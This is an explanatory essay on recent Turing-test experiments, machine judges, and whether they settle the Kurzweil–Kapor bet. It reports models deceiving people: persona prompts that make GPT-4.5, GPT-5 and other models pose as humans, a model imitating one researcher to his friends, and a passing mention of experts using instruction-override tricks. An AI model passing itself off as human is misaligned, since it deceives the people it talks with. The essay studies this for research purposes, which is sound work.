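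Typos and lowercase slang looked human in 2025 because judges associated chatbots with tidy, formal prose. Jones and Bergen expect the results of these tests to shift, perhaps quickly, as people learn what machines can do, so the same model with the same prompt might score quite differently a few years later.

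## Do the results hold for other judges, languages and designs?

Jones and Bergen ran all their three-party games in English, with American students and paid online workers as judges, and the models robustly passed only with a persona prompt. Other researchers have changed the judges, the language, the time limit and the prompt, and their results vary widely. In two three-party tests of GPT-4 models, judges identified the machine at least 90% of the time.

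### Two tests that GPT-4 failed

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. They recruited 210 people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They dropped ten trials because of server faults or participants misunderstanding their roles, which left 37 games between a human and a computer and 37 between a man and a woman. Each person played only once. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witness sat in another room. There was no time limit. Judges gave their verdicts by putting a sticky note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one marked "HUMAN" on the other.

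The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. Judges identified it in 36 of 37 games, a win rate of 3%, and its true rate is unlikely to be above about 14%. The men did far better, fooling the judge in 21 of their 37 games (57%). Turing's criterion compares these two figures, and by that standard the machine failed badly. (One sentence in the paper attaches the results to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical tables make clear which is which.)

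The other test, which Restrepo Echavarría published in 2025, was much smaller. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, describes ten seven-minute games over WhatsApp, with teachers and students as participants and a single prompt for ChatGPT-4. Judges identified the machine in nine of the games. Restrepo Echavarría calculated that judges who were guessing would do this less than 1% of the time, which is the probability of exactly nine right answers (10/1,024, or 0.98%). The usual method also counts the chance of ten right answers, which gives 11/1,024, or 1.07%. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level but, as Giunti points out, not at the 1% level. Temtsin and colleagues mistake this probability for ChatGPT-4's chance of passing the test. With only ten games, ChatGPT-4's true win rate could be as high as about 45%.

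Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to decide about the computer, and only four games ended within five minutes. But in Jones and Bergen's longer, 15-minute games, judges still chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, and Restrepo Echavarría's judges needed only seven minutes to spot ChatGPT-4. Temtsin and colleagues also found that the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy, although accuracy hardly varied in the computer games, where judges gave just one wrong verdict.

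The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023. Temtsin and colleagues chose it after asking several chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, and then holding a ten-question conversation. Jones and Bergen had instead tested several prompts on real judges. The Canterbury prompt specified "formal language" in answers of up to two sentences, but also frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also instructed the model to pause before answering, which a prompt can't make a language model do. Unless the software added a delay, judges could have recognized the machine by its speed.

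GPT-4's score in two-party games had depended heavily on the prompt, so a single untested prompt is poor evidence of the best it can do. Restrepo Echavarría's judges said they recognized ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the human, a problem that a persona who knows little and admits it is meant to prevent.

The choice of judges probably explains less. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines. Judges and foils shared a campus and could ask each other about it, but so could Jones and Bergen's students, who usually chose GPT-4.5 as the human anyway. The laboratory may have helped judges take more care than people playing several games online, because each participant practised with the chat software first and then played one game without distractions.

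Temtsin and colleagues think their result may apply to other language models and that the test won't be worth repeating for several more generations of models. But given the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, it would be worth repeating now. Running it in the same laboratory with a newer model and a well-tested persona prompt would show how much of the 97% was due to the machine.

### A test in Finnish

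In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered the prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail a three-party test in Finnish. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, and colloquial Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

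Thirty-six people completed the game online in May 2026. Each judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. When a judge typed a question, the software sent it to both witnesses and displayed their answers together. The judge then chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation.

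The score is an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Verdicts with the lowest confidence rating count as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. Judges were right in 17 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36 = 0.03. The researchers had decided in advance that any result not significantly different from zero would be a pass, so ChatGPT 5.2 passed.

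With 36 games, that result is very uncertain. The individual scores (1, 0 or −1) have a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36 = 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Counting half of the undecided verdicts as right makes the share of correct verdicts ½ + IR/2, so the true share could be from 35% to 68%. ChatGPT 5.2 might be more convincing than the average Finn, or judges might spot it two times out of three. Their true accuracy would have to be a little over 70% for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing.

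The verdicts after each question give a narrower range. Of the 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The average ratio per participant was −0.03, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.15, so judges were at best slightly better than chance at this stage.

The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than in most experiments, but the judges asked only five questions on average, probably because each participant was playing two roles and waiting for other people to type. A witness in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games typically answered more than twice as many. The software also removed two clues by hiding which witness had answered faster and instructing the model to write about as much as the human had. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that matching the length may have helped the machine.

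Segersven and Henttonen also changed the prompt. Bergen had suggested that models could seem human but might be less able to work out how to do it. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt, and added only the instruction about length. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses incomplete sentences, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and avoids lists and constant friendly validation. This persona is much like the one Jones and Bergen had arrived at by testing. The model didn't need a researcher to supply these ideas, though it may have picked up some of them from published accounts of such experiments.

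Many of the judges' errors came from trusting colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They gave this reason for 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. In imitation games between people, by contrast, language is usually the most reliable way to spot an impostor. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, but the judge took the machine for the human, partly because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Excluding the 23 verdicts based on colloquial Finnish, judges were right 64 times and wrong 55 times, which is still close to chance.

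Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Kapor had predicted this kind of failure. But in the Finnish test, judges did no better than chance when they relied on physical or sensory experience, though they did this in only 14 verdicts. Climbers may have better questions to ask about climbing than most people have about everyday life.

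### When judges can only read

The largest recent study mostly tests tasks other than live conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Three of the six tasks used language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three used vision (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people would look).

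According to a summary by the research index Frontier, human judges labelled the AI conversations as AI in 47% of cases. Like a score from a two-party test, that figure means little without knowing how often they labelled the human conversations as AI. Most judges also read a fixed conversation or a single response and could not ask questions. In the one live test, judges who questioned a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo told them apart every time, but they made some mistakes against LLaMA-3-70B, a model from Meta, with its safeguards disabled. Many of the systems were old when the paper came out, and the newest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

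An earlier study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), compared reading with questioning more directly. It used 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's public two-party game, half with human witnesses and half with machines. The original judges had correctly identified 64.8% of these witnesses. The 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. They called the best version of GPT-4 human in 78% of its transcripts and real people human in 58% of theirs.

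Some of the drop may be due to differences between the two groups, since the readers were undergraduates and the original judges were volunteers from social media. But the readers were about as good as the original judges at recognizing people and ELIZA, and did worse only with the language models. This suggests that the chance to ask a follow-up question matters most when the machine is good. Readers were also less accurate with longer transcripts, possibly because the original judges had ended a game early when something gave the witness away.

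People who come across a conversation on social media are in the same position as the readers, except that nobody has told them to look for a machine. So a machine that fails a live test might still go unnoticed in public.

### When the judge is a machine

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to language models to judge, which is called an inverted Turing test. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, both well below chance. GPT-4 judged real people to be human in 35% of their transcripts and the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 71%. Both models recognized ELIZA every time, so they could identify a machine if it was crude enough.

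GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% on a sample of 50 transcripts when it could see the earlier ones and its own verdicts on them, but not whether those verdicts were right. The paper says this matches the students' accuracy of 58.2%, but 58.2% is how often the students called real people human. Their accuracy was 48.6%, so GPT-4 did better.

Newer models are much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games. The judge had to say which conversation in each pair was with a human. The table shows how often two recent models and the people who had played the original games were right.

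| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona prompt fooled the models as well as the people, cutting the models' accuracy by more than 35 points. It had little effect on GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models. GPTZero judged 89% of the pairs correctly. But it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA doesn't write like a language model, so Hager and colleagues call GPTZero more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

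The two models might score lower when judging a model of their own generation. Both came out after the machines they judged, so their training data may have included text from those machines.

Even so, when a persona led most human judges to choose the machine, the transcripts still contained evidence that could tell it apart from a person, which the judges failed to notice. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) centres on the difference between a judge who fails because the machine's text contains nothing to distinguish it from a person's and one who fails because they don't use the information it contains.

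One study tested the idea on written answers instead of conversations. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Each then made one choice: half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. The models had no instructions to imitate a person.

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with *d*′, where zero means guessing. When people had to pick the AI's answer, *d*′ was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The AI's writing had become more human, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in people's accuracy by itself. People still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which worked for GPT-4 but not for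 GPT-5. GPT-5 used the clues better than people did, with a *d*′ of about 2 when it judged its own generation's answers.

The wording of the question also mattered. Against GPT-5, *d*′ fell from 0.77 to 0.27 when people had to pick the human's answer instead of the AI's. The two tasks are logically the same, since each pair had one human answer and one AI answer. Most three-party tests ask judges to find the human, so they may be using the harder version. Nobody seems to have checked whether the wording has the same effect in live conversation.

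Not every recent result favours machine judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The chatbots may have been unable to tell the difference or may just have rarely accused anyone, and the count alone doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues found that even simple AI judges beat people, but they had trained most of those judges, and none of the people, on examples of human and AI responses. When they gave people and AI judges the same number of examples in three of the vision tasks, people did better at one and the AI judges at the other two.

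### Passing for a particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by having a machine pass for someone the judge knew. They built their system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it one researcher's personality scores, a 2,400-word autobiography, and access to an archive of about 434,000 messages he and his contacts exchanged. His friends judged it in ten-minute chats, but there were too few chats to show whether the system could match the real man or do better than a friend imitating him.

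The results from games without AI show why the game is hard to interpret. When 30 people played in groups of three friends, judges picked the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. Players had to stick to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it. This ruled out asking about a shared holiday, which is probably the first thing a suspicious friend would do. The researcher was also at a disadvantage against his imitator because he had to keep up two chats at once.

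The judges did not know that a machine was playing. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. Those who noticed something wrong often complained that the system overdid the man's habits, with too many emojis or a favourite phrase at the wrong moment. One judge expected the man to push back when called incompetent, but the system didn't.

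Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related experiment in which machines imitated one person's messages, and the judges were either acquaintances of that person or strangers. The machines failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with the strangers. Ordinary Turing tests use strangers as judges, so their results don't show that a machine could replace someone's friend unnoticed.

### Longer sessions, experts and newer models

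As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which AI experts questioned a modern language model and a human foil to try to identify the machine. The closest is the test among rock climbers, who were experts on climbing.

No test appears to have included an hour or more of continuous questioning, either. Some of the Finnish games lasted that long, but no judge asked more than 13 questions. The Canterbury judges could have continued for hours, but half of them had decided about the computer within 12 minutes. People might not use extra time unless the rules require it or they have a reason to keep asking questions.

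Money could supply that reason, but few experiments have offered it. Wellyanto and colleagues paid judges for right answers in the all-human rounds, but paid everyone $10 regardless of the outcome in the rounds with the AI. Rahimov and colleagues offered a bonus in their three-party test, but the machine was a small language model. No experiment has yet tested a strong model with judges who would lose money by failing to identify it.

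The newest machine witness in any of these experiments is ChatGPT 5.2, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might be better at seeming human, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system imitates people and how it scores on conventional performance measures.

Judges may improve too. The students who read Rathi and colleagues' transcripts became more accurate as they went along, without being told whether they were right. Many said they were suspicious of formal writing at first, and later of slang and excessive informality instead. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes studying this over a longer period, on a platform where people and AIs meet repeatedly in group chats and judge one another.

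## Do the results satisfy the terms of the bets?

None of the published experiments meets the terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet or of Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test. Long Bets settles every wager as a win or a loss, so Kurzweil gets no credit for coming close. The experiments are still evidence about who would win if someone held a session under the rules, though people disagree about how strong that evidence is.

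The best results come from Jones and Bergen, whose judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games and GPT-5 in 59% of fifteen-minute games. The table compares the study with fifteen-minute games to the two standards.

| Condition | Fifteen-minute study | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Long, informed, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes for two witnesses together | 2 hours for each witness | At least 2 hours |
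| Judges | Paid online workers | Three people the committee chooses | AI experts |
| Human foils | One online worker per game | Three people the committee chooses | AI experts |
| Motivation | No reward for accuracy | Not specified | All the humans try to make the machine lose |
| Verdict | Choose one of two witnesses | "Human" or "machine" for each of four witnesses, plus a ranking | Any verdict that rates how human the machine seemed |
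| Pass mark | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Two of three judges say "human", and median rank equals or beats those of two foils | Half of the judges rate the machine above at least 20% of the foils |
| Medium | Text | Text | Any that allows natural language |
| Organiser | The researchers | Committee, under the Long Now Foundation | Anyone, if Metaculus administrators accept the test |

The study clearly meets the condition on the medium. GPT-5 also exceeded Barnett's pass mark, which, with one foil per game, requires half of the judges to rate the machine above the foil. But fifteen minutes is not long, and neither the judges nor the foils were chosen for their expertise. The games were also only partly adversarial. Judges knew they were looking for the human, and foils knew they had to convince the judges, but nobody gained anything by exposing the machine.

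Barnett's definition of "long" requires only that the machine communicate with the judges for two hours. Taken literally, this might allow eight judges to chat with the machine for fifteen minutes each, one after another. But Metaculus administrators have to decide whether a test was well designed, and they would be unlikely to accept that one.

Under the bet's rules, a judge has two hours with each witness, 16 times the seven and a half minutes allowed in the longer study. Judges in that study typically saw about eleven replies from each witness. Two hours would allow roughly 90 to 175, depending on whether the witness or the judge types more slowly.

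The choice of foils could matter as much. Jones and Bergen used whoever signed up, but the committee can look for articulate people who know which signs reveal a machine. It must also check that no one gets help from an AI, which is difficult when participants work from home on their own computers.

The bet also depends on who runs the test. Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, and no other Turing test counts, according to a clarification on the market's page.

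However, the experiments' larger sample makes them better evidence in one respect than a session would be. GPT-5's score comes from 150 verdicts, while a session of three trials would produce only nine verdicts about the computer.

### Why a win rate is not the chance of fooling a judge

If a computer fools each of the bet's judges with probability *q*, its chance of winning the vote is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. GPT-5's 59% win rate can't be used as *q* because it measures something else.

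A judge in a three-party test must choose one of the two witnesses as the human. Under the bet's rules, judges rule on each witness separately, so *q* also depends on how readily they say "human".

The bell-curve model used earlier for the two-party tests shows how much this matters. Suppose that the machine's impression on judges is, on average, *d* standard deviations more human than a person's. The difference between one machine's impression and one person's then has a standard deviation of √2, so the machine's win rate is

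*W* = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. A win rate of 59% corresponds to a *d* of 0.33, and 73% to 0.87. If the judges call real people human at rate *h*, they call the machine human at rate

*q* = Φ(*Z*(*h*) + *d*)

where *Z* is the inverse of Φ. The result depends heavily on *h*:

| Real people called human | *q* if the win rate is 59% | Chance of winning the vote | *q* if the win rate is 73% | Chance of winning the vote |
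|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 69% | 81% | 90% |
| 67% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 98% | 97% | Over 99% |

A machine that wins 59% of three-party games might therefore fool 63% or 91% of the bet's judges. In all these cases, using the win rate as *q* understates the machine's chances.

The machine must also meet the ranking condition, which doesn't depend on how readily judges say "human". If the three foils are equally convincing and the judges' impressions are independent, a machine with a 59% win rate has a 71% chance of meeting the condition in one trial under the model. With a 73% win rate, the chance is 88%.

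The most doubtful assumption behind all these figures is that the machine would do as well over two hours against the committee's judges and foils as it did in the experiments. If the new conditions reduced its win rate from 59% to 41%, the machine would still meet the ranking condition in about 40% of trials, and would have a 79% chance of meeting it in at least one of three independent trials. It is unclear from the rules whether one successful trial is enough. If it is, Kurzweil could win with a machine that is noticeably less convincing than the foils. The long interviews and the choice of judges protect Kapor more than the pass mark does.

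### Is the gap a formality?

The best argument that a machine would pass under the bet's rules is that judges did no better when they had three times as long. If a few more minutes had been enough to expose these models, the judges should have done at least slightly better with the extra time.

Two hours is much longer than fifteen minutes, however, and the results do not rule out a slow decline. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower in the longer games. That may have been chance, but if the rate fell another nine points with every tripling of the time, LLaMa would win only about a third of games in which the judge spent two hours with each witness. Nobody has tested conversations close to the length the bet requires.

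Models have also improved since these experiments. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Kurzweil said he expected a large language model to pass the test, but that the models of the time would have to go beyond what they were doing. Models have since done so in almost every measurable respect, but their imitation of people has improved less steadily. With the same persona, the newer GPT-5 had a lower win rate with online workers than GPT-4.5 did, though its games were longer. Developers may have to work specifically on a model's imitation of people, and the makers of commercial models have little reason to do that.

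Two hours would allow kinds of questioning that fifteen minutes does not. A judge could ask about a witness's brother and, an hour later, ask how old the witness was when the brother was born. The judge could also teach the witness a new game and see whether it improves with practice, or start an argument and later check whether the witness still seems annoyed. Rahimov and colleagues write that AI models often have trouble staying consistent over long conversations, although their own chats lasted five minutes at most.

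The machine has to invent a life with enough detail to withstand two hours of questions, without contradicting itself or remembering everything suspiciously well. This is probably harder than keeping track of the conversation. With messages limited to 300 characters, as in Jones and Bergen's games, even 350 messages come to fewer than 20,000 words, and current models can take in far more than that at once. Long sessions would also be hard on the judges, who each have eight hours of interviews in a trial, and on the foils, who each have six. Tired judges may miss things, and tired foils may become curt.

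Expert questioning could make a bigger difference than time alone. Most judges in the experiments made small talk, which language models do well. Marcus argued in 2014 that Eugene Goostman's evasions might fool an untrained judge but became obvious, even irritating, to anyone who understood how such a program worked. Language models are harder to expose this way because they don't rely on a small stock of evasions, but they have other weaknesses. An expert might ask how many words the question contains, then ask "are you sure?" several times. A person would soon be puzzled or annoyed, while a model might recount each time. The expert would also know the latest ways to make a model abandon its instructions, and could try dozens of them in two hours.

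There is some evidence that human and AI text differ in ways experts could detect. GPTZero, the AI-text detector that Hager and colleagues tested, usually identified the human from transcripts of games in which the judges had done little better than guess. The bet's judges couldn't use such a program, but they could learn which features of the text it relies on.

It is less clear that people who merely know a lot about AI would do better. Jones and Bergen found no effect of self-reported knowledge of language models. In Rahimov and colleagues' simpler test, with a persona prompt, people who described their experience with AI as advanced did worse than those who called theirs intermediate. The groups were very small, but the result does not suggest that familiarity is enough. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether the more successful strategies can be taught, which would be more useful for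 the bet than another survey of self-reported knowledge.

On balance, the difference between the experiments and the terms of the bet matters. The fifteen-minute results make it likely that a machine could pass a session with ordinary judges who mostly chat. They are weak evidence about whether it could pass with judges who have practised exposing language models, and under the rules the committee can choose either kind of judge.

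### Were the judges given a fair chance?

Rahimov and colleagues argue that the experiments made it too easy for machines to pass. Besides doubting judges who often fail to recognize ELIZA or who do worse than chance, they criticize how Jones and Bergen organized the games. People received the instructions for judges and witnesses together, which they think may have caused confusion. They also worry that a judge who has identified one machine will expect the next one to behave the same way. Someone who had just talked to ELIZA, for example, might expect the next machine to be equally crude.

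Their evidence for this is that judges became less accurate as they played more games, whereas practice ought to help. But the number of games had a significant effect only among the online workers, not among the students, who also chose GPT-4.5 over the human most of the time. Jones and Bergen didn't tell judges whether they had been right, so the judges could learn little from practice.

The fifteen-minute study came out after this critique and avoids some of the problems. Each participant played four rounds instead of eight, judges recognized ELIZA more reliably, and conversations were longer than the 14 messages typical of Rahimov and colleagues' experiment. But participants still played both roles, took no quiz on the instructions, and earned no bonus for a right answer.

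Rahimov and colleagues' three-party test came closer to Barnett's idea of an adversarial test. Each person had only one role, and the judge and the human foil each received an extra $0.50 if the judge was right, which gave them a small incentive to work together against the machine. Judges identified the machine 71% of the time, even when it had a persona prompt.

Rahimov and colleagues tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) as the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's games. Their results show that a stricter test can expose a very small model that passes an easier one, but not that it would expose GPT-5. The researchers acknowledge that a more advanced model might do better. Repeating their experiment with a strong model would be inexpensive and far more informative.

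Their data on what to ask are also limited. Judges who talked about the weather were right 73% of the time, and those who discussed daily activities 67%. For five less common topics, including humour, logic and human experience, the figure was 83%, which must mean five right answers out of six, since none of those topics came up in more than two conversations.

A trader on Manifold complained more crudely that Jones and Bergen's judges were "not exactly smart", because someone who mistakes the machine for the human more than half the time would do better to choose at random. That is true, but the judges would have had to know that their instincts were misleading them, and nobody had told them. The bet's judges may not find out either, unless the committee lets them practise.

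Rahimov and colleagues' proposals for a better test go well beyond the bet's terms. They suggest using experts as judges and foils, adding voice and video, and possibly letting both the machine and the human use the internet and other AI systems. The bet allows only text and forbids the humans from using such aids. Another Manifold trader took a "high-quality" test to mean AI experts as judges, foils with doctorates in science or engineering, and hours for each interview. The bet requires the long interviews but not the expert judges or the foils with doctorates. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet with a test that many critics would still consider too easy.

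### Why there may be no official session for years

Under Kurzweil's rules, nobody has to hold a session before 2029. Kurzweil has more reason than Kapor to call one, because a pass would win him the bet at once and a failure wouldn't lose it. But he would have to find the money for it.

The interviews for three trials would take 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of foils' time, which would cost $12,600 at $100 an hour. Preparing the machine, recruiting people and guarding against cheating would add to that. An AI company or a wealthy sponsor could afford this, but it is a lot to spend on a $20,000 bet whose winnings go to charity. A sponsor would also need Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation to call the session.

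The committee would then have to agree on the details, over which it has a great deal of discretion. It could choose three retired teachers who have never used a chatbot, or three people who look for flaws in language models for a living. It could tell the judges that exactly one witness is a machine, or leave them to guess. The same computer might pass under some of these choices and fail under others. Where the rules don't cover a detail, the committee must follow Turing's 1950 paper, but both sides could cite that paper in their favor. Kurzweil could point out that Turing's forecast was about an average judge, and Kapor could point out that Turing let the judge ask about almost anything.

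One Manifold trader thought the committee might want more evidence than the votes of two out of three judges. The rules fix that threshold for each trial, so the committee can't change it just to get more data, but it could hold more than three trials.

Finding a suitable machine is another obstacle, because developers train commercial models to say that they are AI. One trader in Manifold's market on high-quality Turing tests sold their shares for this reason, arguing that leading models would be "heavily constrained to not appear human" and that the test would have to wait years for someone to build a less constrained one. The trader who doubted that any company would train an AI to lie well enough concluded that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet.

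The experiments are strong evidence that such a machine would not need special training. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were both commercial models, and a prompt was enough to make them pose as people. In UC San Diego's announcement, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" and said they seemed to be really good at it. Keeping up the pretence for two hours while experts try to break it may be harder. But a sponsor could also retrain a model that anyone can download, such as LLaMa, which did about as well as the human foils in the fifteen-minute games.

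Using a downloadable model would also ensure that the machine was still available for the session. The bet requires a machine that can take part, so a high score by a model that has since been withdrawn doesn't help Kurzweil. GPT-4.5, which had the best score in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has been withdrawn and probably can't compete. A company could also withdraw a newer model while the committee was still choosing its judges.

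These obstacles may explain part of the difference between Metaculus's and Manifold's forecasts. Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025, while a Manifold market about the same test stood at 54% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of one user's markets. The forecasts come from different crowds at different times, but some Manifold traders were plainly worried that the bet could fail for reasons that have little to do with machines' abilities.

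Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, even if that is because no one held a proper session. Such a win would meet the terms of the bet without settling the two men's disagreement, which was about what machines would be able to do. The foundation is supposed to hold a final session in 2029, which should prevent this outcome if it can find the money and a machine. If it doesn't, one of the men might still concede. A Manifold trader thought Kurzweil might concede for lack of a machine that would lie, or Kapor might if he became convinced that machines could pass.

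### Could a machine fail by seeming too capable?

Judges might recognize a machine because it knew too much, wrote too well or answered too fast, so Kurzweil expects that a machine will have to appear less capable than it is to pass. Some people think Kapor should not win the bet because a machine was recognized in this way, since being obviously cleverer than a human does not show a lack of intelligence.

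The rules contain no such exception. If two of the judges say "machine" because the computer translated a page of Welsh in three seconds, the computer has failed. Kurzweil might argue that this result was unfair or contrary to Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. Either would be a reason to change the rules, but he would need Kapor's agreement to do so.

Kurzweil would also have trouble arguing that nobody foresaw the problem. In the arguments published alongside the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), he wrote that once a computer reached the human level it would "necessarily soar past it", because electronic circuits were already at least ten million times faster than connections in the brain. He expected machines to be superhuman in some ways by the time they passed, and he still accepted a test of whether they could pass for human.

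Kapor expected machines to fail because of "what the computer does not know and cannot know". He thought that a machine educated by scanning a library might resemble a savant, with extraordinary abilities in one area and severe limitations elsewhere, and that a judge would easily tell it from an ordinary person. If the judges caught a machine only because it was too quick or too well informed, Kapor would win the bet without having been right about why machines would fail.

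A Manifold trader answered the complaint by pointing out that Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely, not just about being smart. The trader added that Turing deliberately set a test that takes more than intelligence, so that no one could doubt a machine that passed. This is the better reading of both the rules and the essays, because a machine in this test has to predict what a person would say, including what a person would get wrong or refuse to attempt.

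The most obvious signs of superhuman ability are easy to hide. Jones and Bergen did so by delaying replies and using a persona that admitted ignorance. An expert with two hours could look for subtler signs, such as never losing track of an argument or being equally well informed about cricket, plumbing and tax law. A machine that gave itself away like this would have failed the task the bettors agreed on.

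## Does passing show what the test was meant to show?

A machine might fail the Kurzweil–Kapor test by seeming too capable. A machine that could pass without being very intelligent would be a worse problem for both men, because they treated a pass as a sign of human-level intelligence. Philosophers attacked that inference long before any machine came close to passing, so they mostly had to argue from imaginary machines. The experiments now provide some evidence from real machines.

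### Why a pass might show intelligence

The argument for inferring thought from conversation is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an early version by René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to suit whatever people said to it. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, whereas a machine would need a separate mechanism for each.

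A judge in the Turing test can raise any subject and follow up any answer. No programmer can prepare for every question, so a machine that keeps answering sensibly must be working out its answers, and doing that in every field takes general ability. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan.

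Jones and Bergen think the Turing test has a similar advantage over most AI benchmarks, which ask fixed questions on narrow subjects. A model may have memorized the benchmark's answers or found a shortcut, but a judge who notices a weakness can keep asking about it. Leora Morgenstern, an AI researcher, told MIT Technology Review that the Loebner contests were not valid tests because Turing wanted a freewheeling conversation in which the witness had to answer the question.

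This argument works only if judges use their freedom. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judges seldom tested knowledge or reasoning and typically read only a few replies from each witness. Winning such a game is good evidence of skill at small talk but weak evidence of general ability.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a perfect performance would not be enough. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine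 repeats the search, using everything typed so far.

The machine would always have a sensible answer, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies would be the programmers'. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until someone finds out how he does it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

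Block considered the obvious objection that nobody could build the machine. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller machine would store only one reply to each thing the judge might type, but if the judge types half of the sentences, it still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Even four sentences from the judge could be chosen in 10⁶⁰ ways. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers, so it can't have a stored reply for each of those ways.

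Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. That was enough to defeat his main target, the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because one imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. But Kurzweil and Kapor needed only to treat a pass as evidence. If every machine that anyone could actually enter has to generalize from what it has learned, then a pass is evidence that a machine can generalize, even if an impossibly large table could pass without doing so.

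Anyone who uses that defence concedes part of Block's argument, since it relies on knowing something about how the machine works. Block made the same point about a proposal to count sensible answers as intelligence only if the machine avoids an explosive search. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his conclusion altogether and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

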